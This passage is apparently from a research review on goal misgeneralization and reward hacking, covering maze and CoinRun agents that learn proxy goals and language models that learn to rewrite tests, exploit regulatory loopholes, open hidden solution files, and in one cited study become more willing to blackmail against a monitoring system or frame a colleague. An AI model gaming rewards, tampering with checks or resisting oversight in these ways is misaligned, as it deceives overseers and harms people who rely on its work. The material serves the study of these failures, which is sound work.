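In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, so position could not serve as the proxy. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The mouse went to the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to get there. Nothing in the training data favoured colour over shape, because the goal had always been both yellow and a diagonal line.

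Image classifiers can show the same preference. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, made training sets of simple pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They tested the networks on pictures that combined these features differently, so that each answer showed which feature the network used. Three kinds of network all relied mainly on colour, across ten runs with different starting parameters. When colour was not among the competing features, the networks relied mainly on size.

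Scimeca and colleagues attribute this to the number of parameter settings that produce each solution. Settings that use the preferred feature fill a much larger part of parameter space, and the preferred features also have shorter descriptions. Colour is simple in this sense because, as *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) points out, a network can recognize it from a single pixel. A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, applies the idea to goals. In a network with three parameters, the settings that produce a simple goal might form a surface because the goal fixes only one parameter, while those for a more complex goal that fixes two would form a line, which training is less likely to hit. The complexity λ in Elliott and colleagues' analysis measures something similar.

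The post gives this as an intuition, without experiments, and a commenter suggests that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) provides some support for the commenter's suggestion. It finds that networks first learn the features that vary most in the raw data. In its example dataset of coloured digits, colour alone accounted for about a quarter of the variation between images.

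### More than a thousand retrained agents

A preference for colour does not fully explain the gem result. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the original test. The program shrank each picture from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent received it, which made lines invisible in about half of the mazes but gems in only about a fifth. In many trials, therefore, the mouse couldn't see the red line.

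The researchers built a simpler version with small mazes, pure colours and objects that were always visible, and trained more than 1,000 agents in it. Most of the first 100 still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many of the same agents chose a green line over the gem.

The likely reason is how computers encode colour. A picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so a network can detect a yellow line in either of those two grids. An agent that relies on the red grid detects the yellow gem but not the green line. An agent that relies on the green grid detects both and can choose between them by shape. Which grid an agent uses seems arbitrary. When choosing between a red line and a green one on black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly. This choice accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly they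 preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

These agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting parameters and the mazes the generator produced. Apart from chance differences between samples, the agents had the same coverage, yet they learned different preferences. Some preferences were rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If that is the true rate, a designer who tested ten such agents would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding one with this preference.

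The colour grids don't fully explain the agents' choices. Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background could detect it only in the red grid, where a yellow line looks the same. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, but the agents split about evenly between the two, and the researchers don't know why.

### Two proxies from one training run

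Parts of a single agent can learn different proxies from the same experience. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates the return from the current state. Langosco and colleagues examined both in an agent trained on CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

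The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, so an actor with the critic's goal should have stayed there or turned back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, because the two have different inductive biases.

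Coverage can't explain this difference, because both learned from the same episodes. But the area beyond the wall was new to both, so the critic's lower estimates there may reflect an unfamiliar picture rather than a stable preference for the wall. Either way, a designer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

### 298 agents with known histories

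Brown and Young studied how an agent's earlier training affects the goal it ends up with. They trained each agent for 3 million steps to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, in random 8-by-8 mazes. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents had no further training. The researchers trained copies of these twelve on a second object, which gave 96 more agents. They trained another 190 with a distractor, an object that gave no reward, for a total of 298. They then tested every agent on the same 276 pairs of objects, including objects with a colour or shape that no agent had been trained to reach.

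Most agents had coherent preferences, as the scores predicted about 90 per cent of held-out choices. Shape usually counted for more than colour, but this depended on the object. An agent trained on red crosses mainly sought crosses, while one trained on red diamonds mainly sought red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Of all the shapes and colours, the cross had the strongest influence and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

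Agents kept their preferences from the first stage of training through the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still valued blue objects and diamonds, although neither brought any reward in the second stage.

Earlier training also affected what an agent learned next. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. This is plausibly because seeking red things already worked in the second stage, so the agent had little to gain from learning about crosses. Reversing the order of two objects could therefore change the final preferences considerably if the objects shared a feature, but it had no strong effect if they had nothing in common.

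### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour or shape. The model changes these numbers step by step, as training would. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

where φ marks which features the object has and w is the list of ten numbers. The matrix S sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. If the object is alone in a maze, the model predicts that the agent will reach it with probability

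p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

In each stage of training, the model takes 100 small steps that increase p + τh(p), where h(p) is the entropy of p. Entropy is largest when p is one half, so this term stops p from reaching 1. Without a distractor, p + τh(p) stops increasing when v reaches 1/τ. Each later stage starts with the value of w from the end of the previous one.

A simplified example shows how this reproduces the effects of training history. Suppose every feature starts at zero and learns independently at the same speed, and training on an object continues until its value reaches 1.4, close to the limit in the fitted model.

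| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

In the second row, the first stage gives red and diamond 0.70 each. A red cross therefore starts the second stage with a value of 0.70 and needs only 0.70 more, which red and cross share equally. The cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage, and the diamond keeps its 0.70.

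In the real model, features are learned at different speeds. The fitted strengths are 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for pluses and rings, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. These strengths match the behaviour of the agent trained on red diamonds, since red is stronger than diamond but weaker than cross.

The model has 57 fitted numbers, which all 298 agents share. Brown and Young measured its error by the KL divergence between the predicted and observed outcomes, which is zero for a perfect prediction. They compared it with simpler versions:

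| Method | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting only to single-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| All stages, but ignoring their order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

When the researchers held out a quarter of the training histories at a time, the error was 0.153, almost the same as for the full fit. No model that gives each agent one score per object could get below 0.092, and reaching that would take 7,152 fitted scores. In 88 per cent of pairs, excluding near ties, the model correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. This fell to 79 per cent when the researchers excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

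The much larger error of the last-stage version is good evidence that earlier training shapes the goal. But ignoring the order of the stages increased the error only slightly, so which objects an agent has trained on matters more than the order. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history, with one type of network and only PPO. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found differences between seeds, which suggests that some of these agents might have turned out differently if retrained.

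### Why colour won in one study and shape in the other

One difference between the studies is how well the agents could see shapes. In the original gem test, an object in a large maze covered only a few pixels, if it was visible at all. Brown and Young drew each square of the maze 16 pixels wide, which is enough to tell a cross from a ring.

Most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line when both were easy to see, so visibility can't be the whole explanation. The choice of colours matters too. A yellow gem matches a yellow line in both the red and green grids, while a red line matches it in only the red grid. Brown and Young's red, green and blue each use a single grid, so no colour had this advantage. The studies also differed in shapes, backgrounds and networks, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

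Brown and Young attribute their result to a known bias towards shape in convolutional networks, the type commonly used for images. However, *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, which they cite for this, studied networks deliberately trained to name objects by shape, and describes recognizing colour as the much simpler task. Scimeca and colleagues' networks, which included a convolutional one, favoured colour. The results suggest that the preference depends on which colours and shapes are involved and how they appear in the input. They don't support a general rule that agents prefer either colour or shape, so a designer would need to measure the preference for each new task.

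### Adding objects that separate the features

Advocates of better coverage can reply that inductive bias determined the goal only because the training data did not. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe proxy goals as a result of incomplete coverage of the possible environments. If the training mazes had also contained red lines that earned reward and yellow gems that earned none, a mouse that went for anything yellow would have earned a lower return. With enough of these mazes, training should correct the mouse's behavior, whatever its initial preference.

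Brown and Young's distractors are a version of this remedy. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red plus. Redness no longer identifies the goal, but shape does. In the simplified model, each update changes the features in proportion to

(1 − P_goal) × goal features − P_distractor × distractor features

where each P is the current probability of reaching that object. If the agent is equally likely at first to reach the goal, the distractor or neither, the cross gains 2/3, red gains 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and the plus loses 1/3. Without the distractor, red and cross would gain equally. A blue plus would not have this effect, because both redness and shape would still identify the goal. A distractor therefore separates colour from shape only if it shares one of them with the goal.

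The distractor runs support this account, but only indirectly. When Brown and Young fitted their model to agents trained without distractors, it predicted the preferences of agents trained with them about as well as it fitted the full set. The prediction error was 0.154, compared with 0.366 for assuming equal probabilities. The formula for distractors therefore seems roughly right on average. Brown and Young chart these agents' preferences but do not calculate how much a distractor changed the preferences of otherwise identical agents, so the size of the effect is unclear.

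Inductive bias also affects how much coverage is enough. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the answer from how available it is, or roughly how easily a network can extract it. In its experiments, classifiers sometimes relied on a more available feature even when another predicted the answer better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' dish mazes fit this pattern, since ordinary training worked with fewer distinguishing mazes when the dish was less prominent in the input. The two sides of the argument are therefore compatible when some distinguishing situations exist, because a stronger bias towards the proxy means that more of them are needed.

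### Keeping more than one reward open

Designers who can't add training situations that distinguish between possible goals can still avoid committing to a single one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) applies this idea to classifiers by training a network with several output branches that all fit the labelled data but give unrelated answers on unlabelled examples from the new setting. A person then labels a few of the most informative of these examples, and the program keeps the branch that gets the most of them right.

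Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning in *CoinRun*, using a proprietary algorithm called ACE. Their agent first trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, saving images but receiving no rewards. ACE used these images and the agent's earlier experience to produce two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. The agent could either maximize the average of the two or show a person an example of each and ask which was correct. It then trained on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the reward.

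| Agent | Share of 50,000 test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves and jumps to the right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the reward | 71.7% |

In one level, the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. This supports the view that the ACE agent's goal had changed. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Without a result for an agent trained with the true reward on levels with moved coins, it is hard to tell how many of those failures were due to lack of skill.

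ACE still needs coverage of levels that distinguish the two rewards, since the agent had to see coins in new places before the algorithm could tell the rewards apart. But it reduces the feedback needed in those levels to a single answer, which is useful if designers can collect observations from the new setting but can't easily score what happens there.

A language model can supply the feedback instead of a person. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained a mouse for 50 million steps with the cheese in or near the upper right corner. They gave the language model GPT-4 Turbo examples of the mouse's routes and asked how the mouse's training might fail to generalize. In 80 per cent of queries, the model's response included the point that the cheese could not be told apart from its location.

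The researchers next ran the mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and the language model picked the better route from each pair. They used 1,800 such pairs to train a reward model, a network that predicts which route the language model would pick. They then trained the mouse in the original mazes for another 25 million steps, using this network's output as the reward.

When the cheese was placed in regions of sizes 2 to 7 and 9 during training, this mouse did better in the test mazes than one trained with the original reward. The improvement was greatest at size 4. At size 1, the cheese was always in the corner, so the new reward had nothing to penalize and made no difference. A better reward can therefore strengthen the signal from a few levels that distinguish the two goals, but training still has to include such levels.

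The language model solved only 10 per cent of mazes itself but was right 77 per cent of the time when judging whether a route reached the cheese. Half of the routes in that test reached it, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent.

### Asking for help

An agent could also keep the goal it has and hand over control to an expert when it encounters something unfamiliar. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this problem, in which the agent never interacts with the expert during training. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) had tested the idea on CoinRun. An agent trained with the coin at the end of each level played 1,000 levels with the coin elsewhere, and it could ask for a move from a second agent trained on levels of that kind.

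Asking for help whenever the agent was unsure of its next action helped it get more coins. But it mostly asked after it had reached the far wall, and rarely when it reached the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of the help came before the agent had passed the coin. A program that looked for unusual observations did only about as well as random asking.

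To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. The controller that received the raw picture asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal representation of the picture asked 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it, and tended to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

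Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all. The controller's behaviour doesn't prove this, but the suggestion fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin had no discernible effect on the critic. During training, the agent could earn every reward without detecting the coin, so it had no incentive to learn to represent it. If the network has discarded the feature that separates two goals, the agent's uncertainty can't reveal when they conflict. A method that works from the original images, as ACE does, might still detect the conflict.

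## Language models: exploration and flawed rewards

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the state is the user's prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. Each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and a complete response is an episode. A program, a person or another model then scores the response. Training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible texts, so what the model learns depends on which responses it tends to write.

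GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If one response in a group of eight earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.125. The update then makes the successful response more likely, with a weight of 0.875, and each of the others less likely, with a weight of 0.125. (Some versions also rescale these weights.) If all eight earn 0, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly strengthens responses that the model already samples, which depend largely on pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of texts.

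### The coverage principle

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how well a pre-trained model covers good responses. They compare the model with a target distribution, such as the one that produced its training texts. If the target gives response y to prompt x with probability π(y | x), and the model gives it with probability π̂(y | x), the coverage profile is

Cov(N) = probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

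for a random prompt and a response drawn from the target. In words, it is the share of target responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so a lower value is better. The concentrability coefficient uses the same kind of ratio but takes its largest value, while Cov(N) counts how often the ratio is large.

Suppose the model matches the target exactly on 90 per cent of problems. On the remaining, harder 10 per cent, the target always uses a certain trick, and the model uses it once in 1,000 responses. Then Cov(100) is 0.1 and Cov(2,000) is zero. On one of the harder problems, 100 responses from the model have about a 10 per cent chance of including the trick, and 2,000 have about an 86 per cent chance.

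Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage of responses is necessary and sufficient for this to work. With a number of samples proportional to N, the method falls short of the target's reward by roughly Cov(N). The role of coverage in training methods such as GRPO is less well understood, though researchers suspect that some form of it is necessary.

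Developers usually track pre-training by cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives high probability to the actual text. A better model could reduce it by at most the average of log(π/π̂), which can be modest even when the model is very unlikely to give the right response to some problems. In the example above, this average is 0.1 × log 1,000, or about 0.69. A second model that makes the right response half as likely as it should be on every problem has an average of log 2, which is also about 0.69. But the second model needs only a few samples to find the right response to any problem, while the model in the example usually fails on a tenth of the problems even with 100 samples.

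Cross-entropy also adds up over every token, so small errors accumulate in long responses even if the model can still find good responses. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that the removable part of cross-entropy grew in proportion to response length, while coverage did not depend on length. Cross-entropy kept improving during training even when coverage got worse. For large N, coverage predicted whether at least one of N responses would be correct better than cross-entropy did.

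Calculating the coverage profile requires the target probabilities, which developers know in a toy task but not for text from the internet, so Chen and colleagues propose substitutes that developers can estimate. A good profile also doesn't guarantee that the model covers every rare response. If a response has a probability of 0.001 under the target and zero under the model, the gap raises Cov(N) by only 0.001, but no amount of sampling from the model will produce that response, whether it is a valuable idea or a way to cheat.

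### How many responses it takes to find an exploit

If a response has probability p, the chance of sampling it at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An exploit with a probability of 0.0001 per response has about a 19 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 2,048 responses (256 groups of eight), and a 98 per cent chance in 40,960 responses.

| Probability per response | Chance in 2,048 responses | Chance in 40,960 responses |
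|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 0.0001 | 19% | 98% |
| 0.001 | 87% | Over 99.9% |

A short trial run can therefore miss an exploit that a longer run of the same training would almost certainly find. The formula assumes that p stays fixed, but training constantly changes it, and a single success may not establish a habit. A model's choices can also limit what it tries in training, so the true chance of finding the exploit may be lower than the formula gives. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when hacking will become detectable, including when the number of sampled responses changes.

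Earlier training can raise p considerably. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to combine some numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file and a second file tests it, but the model can edit both. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, or by changing the target or rewriting the test so that any answer passes. Under reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat.

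The researchers then took the models that hadn't cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the editable test, so about 1.2 per cent of the solutions were cheats. Several of the models now learned to cheat. One, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating more than 96 per cent of the time, but it hardly ever cheated when the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning.

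The examples also affected how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, while a model that had discovered cheating through reinforcement learning alone changed the target. Both models could have used either exploit, so this is good evidence that earlier training influences which exploit a model finds.

Reinforcement learning may sometimes give a model new abilities as well as strengthen existing ones. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave models 64 attempts at each problem and counted the problems they solved at least once. Of 100 questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first, the original model solved 77 and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. A model fine-tuned on demonstrations for the same training problems solved 73. Of 100 maths problems,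 which the training did not include, the model solved 84 both before and after reinforcement learning.

A model can be very unlikely to complete a whole chain of familiar steps, so making each step more reliable could allow it to solve new problems. Zhai and colleagues found that training mostly shifted the model towards strategies it already had and improved how it used the information it retrieved. But the gain was only four questions, and a rare ability can go undetected in 64 attempts. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has about a 53 per cent chance of failing all 64.

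### The same exploit under two rewards

Sampling more responses makes a rare one more likely to appear, but the reward determines whether the model learns to repeat it. Suppose a group of eight responses contains two correct solutions, one exploit and five failures. If the reward function mistakenly scores the exploit as correct, the group's average reward is 0.375 and the exploit gets a weight of 0.625, so training makes it more likely. If the function correctly scores it as a failure, the average is 0.25 and the weight is −0.25, so training makes it less likely.

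Passing the tests is a proxy for solving the problem, and a model that can edit the tests can do the first without the second. Training can penalize this only if the model tries editing the tests and the reward function detects the cheating. In some runs, Khalifa and colleagues used a program that detected tampering and reduced the reward by 25, 50 or 75 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate fell below 20 per cent, with larger penalties reducing it more, and the model kept improving at the puzzles. Telling the model not to tamper with the files also reduced cheating, but with the strictest instructions the model stopped solving the puzzles altogether.

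Too little exploration can leave a model with a strategy that earns less than an available alternative. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of small safety games into text. In one game, Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track and earns reward for crossing arrows on the way. GPT-5-mini, which had no training in the game, stepped back and forth over one arrow and earned an average reward of 9.4. Another model completed laps and earned 24.1, so GPT-5-mini's strategy was poor even by the visible reward.

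Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models on several of the games. The visible reward rose, but a hidden score for the intended behaviour stayed flat or fell. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, which let the models settle on a rewarding strategy before finding a safe one. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor an entropy bonus, which rewards more varied actions, solved the problem. In some of these games, however, the visible reward is deliberately wrong, so finding the safe strategy wouldn't help unless it earned at least as much visible reward.

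If the reward is flawed, a thorough search is more likely to find the flaw. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied this with simulated regulations. In 32 of their 72 settings, they reconstructed real rules as they stood before authorities closed known loopholes. The prompt asked for a plan that would score well under the rules and did not mention loopholes. Each time the model exploited a loophole, the program added a rule against it, and later plans that broke the new rule earned nothing. This pushed the model to keep finding new loopholes, much as a novelty bonus would have.

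Reinforcement learning rediscovered 61 per cent of the known loopholes. Sampling the same number of plans from the original model found 54 per cent, so most of the loopholes could be found without this training. Liu and colleagues also found that regularizing the training, which restrains how it changes the model, slowed this exploration but did not suppress it. If the reward were correct, slower exploration would be a drawback, because training would have fewer chances to expose a proxy.

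### Why some exploits spread and others don't

Finding an exploit doesn't always lead a model to use it more. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied ordinary mistakes in the tests for a set of short programming tasks. The original tests, about three per task, accept some wrong programs. Zhang trained small models on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using either these tests or a different set of about 105 per task.

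The share of wrong programs that earned reward under the original tests stayed level from the first few steps. The models had already produced the same wrong outputs before training. On new tasks, the two versions of the main model differed by only 0.2 percentage points. For these models and this length of training, the flawed tests appear to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the models to exploit the tests.

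Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer an explanation for why other studies find that hacking grows. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer per problem, and they varied how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13 per cent of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5 per cent. When all 64 accepted the same one, the average rose to 16 per cent, though the runs varied too much to show a real increase. At three times the learning rate, the share rose by about 60 percentage points, and it rose in all ten runs.

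The problems affect each other because they share the network's parameters. Training on a problem that accepts a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give that answer on other problems, and training on one that rejects it makes the model less likely to. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that accepted the same answer no longer mattered. Problems that reject a wrong answer are like mazes with misplaced cheese, because in both cases the proxy loses reward.

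This could explain why cheating took over in the number puzzles but not in Zhang's programming tasks. Rewriting the test works on every puzzle, whereas a wrong program that passes one task's tests is unlikely to pass another's. Li and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis, and the studies also differ in the models used and in how obvious the exploits were.

### A flawed reward or missing coverage?

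To predict whether more exploration will help, a designer must first know whether the reward is right. When InstructGPT gave advice on stealing from a grocery store, it was unclear whether its reward was at fault. If its raters would have preferred a polite refusal, training on more harmful requests, with more refusals for the raters to compare, should have corrected the model. But if they would have preferred the advice, sampling more responses would have reinforced it.

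If the raters disagreed with each other, the signal would have been weak either way. Suppose 60 per cent of them would have preferred a refusal and 40 per cent the advice, and that harmful requests made up 1 per cent of the prompts. If each preference counts as a reward of 1, a model that always refuses such requests earns only (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.01 = 0.002 more per prompt than one that always gives the advice. Training could easily miss so small a difference. If the raters' preferences were the other way round, the reward would favour the advice by the same small amount. (These shares are invented.)

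The harmful answer looks the same in all of these cases. The training records can't show which case applies if no rater ever saw a refusal to such a request, and new raters may judge refusals differently than the original ones would have. Designers can reduce this uncertainty by collecting ratings of refusals before training, at least for the kinds of harmful request they can anticipate.

### Finding an exploit within a conversation

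A language model can also find and reuse an exploit without training, because it can refer back to earlier text. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with Hack-Verifiable TextArena, which adds a simulated file system to text games and plants exploits in it, such as a hidden file that contains the solution. The program records a hack whenever the model opens that file, so nobody has to judge the model's intentions.

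In one experiment, models played series of ten Wordle games and could see everything from the earlier games in the series. Three of the five models hacked, and each of those three played 20 series. The first hack often came only after several games of wins and losses. Once a model had hacked, it almost always did so again. In separate experiments with single games, most models hacked more often when the games were harder. Forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it.

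The models' weights did not change, so this learning happened within the context and ends with it, unless developers later train on the transcripts. The repetition is weak evidence of a changed goal. After the first hack, the context contains the location of the solution file, which makes the next hack much easier. Some models are also more inclined to hack than others, so games that follow a hack come disproportionately from those models. Even so, a one-game safety test could miss an exploit that the model would find by the fifth game.

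### Whether reward hacking changes other behaviour

Rewarding an exploit during training may also affect a model's behavior outside the tasks where the exploit worked. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reported that models that learned to exploit coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) replicated this with the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

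The model trained on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code. The prompt contained hints about these exploits, so the model hardly needed to explore. In the runs where the model learned to hack, almost every response used an exploit by the end of training.

Jose and Stastny then tested the model in situations unrelated to coding tests. An automated auditor scored its behaviour across many conversations, using eight scales that included deception and cooperation with harmful requests. In one further scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The overall score was the average of all ten measures, and a higher score meant more misalignment.

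Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack. The five ordinary training runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs that never learned to hack showed no increase, and models trained on a version of the tasks without the flaws were also less misaligned. This suggests that learning to hack, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the increase. The flawed reward led to behaviour that training had never rewarded, such as blackmail and framing a colleague.

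The way the training prompt described hacking had a large effect on the model's misalignment. In some runs, Jose and Stastny used a technique called inoculation prompting, adding a statement that reward hacking was acceptable for this task. The model still learned to hack, but its misalignment score was close to that of models that had never learned to hack. The exploits and rewards were the same with or without the statement, so a record of them alone would not have predicted how the model would behave elsewhere.

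Changing the model's stated attitude beforehand did not have the same effect. The researchers trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and it then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, all four of its training runs scored higher than any ordinary run, at between 0.37 and 0.55.

These results come from one model and one set of tasks, and other open attempts have had less clear results. In some, models reliably learned to hack but became misaligned only in certain tests or runs. In another, training on more varied coding tasks produced frequent hacking but almost no other misalignment. Jose and Stastny also note that an earlier replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

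The evidence that hacking spreads to other kinds of hacking is more consistent. Khalifa and colleagues tested their puzzle-trained models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, they measured the share that another language model judged to be cheating. This share rose from 3 per cent before training to 38 per cent after all of it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4 to 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3 per cent after fine-tuning but 17 per cent after reinforcement learning.

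In the puzzles, the models had learned to rewrite the test. They could not simply repeat this on HumanEval, where they instead copied expected answers into their programs. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports transfer between even less similar behaviours. Training a model to game code tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent. Training it on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming code tests from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent.

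A better reward can also change behavior on other tasks. When Khalifa and colleagues penalized tampering in the number puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of cheating on HumanEval also fell, from 38 to 15 per cent with the largest penalty. The penalty worked only because the model had tried tampering while the program was checking for it.

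## Whether coverage measurements can predict the learned goal

Researchers usually find out which goal an agent has learned by training it and then putting it in situations where the candidate goals conflict. If designers could predict the goal from the training data, or even from the plan for a training run, they could fix problems earlier and with less effort. To make that prediction, they could measure the share of possible states the agent visits, how evenly it spreads its visits, the share of training situations where the candidate goals conflict, the return that a policy pursuing the proxy would lose, or how often the unwanted behaviour occurs before training. These measures can rank the same two runs differently, and no published study appears to have compared them as predictors of a learned goal.

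### Two runs in a 100-cell maze

Suppose a maze has 100 open cells and its walls never change. In run A, the mouse visits all 100 cells and the cheese is always in the corner. In run B, the mouse visits only 60 cells, but in 10 per cent of levels the cheese is in another cell, chosen at random. Assume each mouse divides its time equally among the cells it visits, and ignore discounting and the few levels where the moved cheese lies on the way to the corner.

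| Measure | What a designer must know beforehand | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cells visited | What counts as a state, and how many there are | 100% | 60% |
| Visitation entropy over cells | What counts as a state, or how similar two states are | 6.6 bits | 5.9 bits |
| Share of mouse-and-cheese positions visited | That the position of the cheese matters | 1% | Up to 60% |
| Share of distinguishing levels | Both goals | 0% | 10% |
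| Return lost by a mouse that stays in the corner | Both goals, a policy that pursues the proxy, and a correct reward | 0 | 0.10 |
| Rate of corner-seeking before training | The proxy, a way to detect it, and the starting network | Same as B | Same as A |

Run A looks better if the designer counts only the mouse's positions, but its data fit "reach the corner" exactly as well as "reach the cheese". If the designer instead counts levels that distinguish these two goals, run B looks better.

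The result changes again when coverage is measured over pairs of mouse and cheese positions. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs, and run A contains only 100 of them, so its coverage falls from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. Run B contains up to 6,000 pairs, or 60 per cent, if the mouse visits each of its 60 cells with the cheese in every position.

Run B doesn't always have more pairs than run A, however. Suppose the moved cheese always goes to the same cell. If the mouse visits all 60 cells with the cheese in either place, run B has 120 pairs, still more than run A. If it visits only 30 cells when the cheese has moved, run B has 90 pairs, fewer than run A. Even with 120 pairs, run B has a lower entropy over pairs than run A (6.4 bits versus 6.6), because the cheese is in the corner 90 per cent of the time. The share of distinguishing levels is 10 per cent in all these cases.

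That share can be misleading too. If the moved cheese were always in one of the 40 cells that the mouse never enters, run B would still have 10 per cent distinguishing levels, but the mouse would never earn a reward in those levels. A designer would also need to record how often the mouse reaches the moved cheese.

### Measures that don't mention a goal

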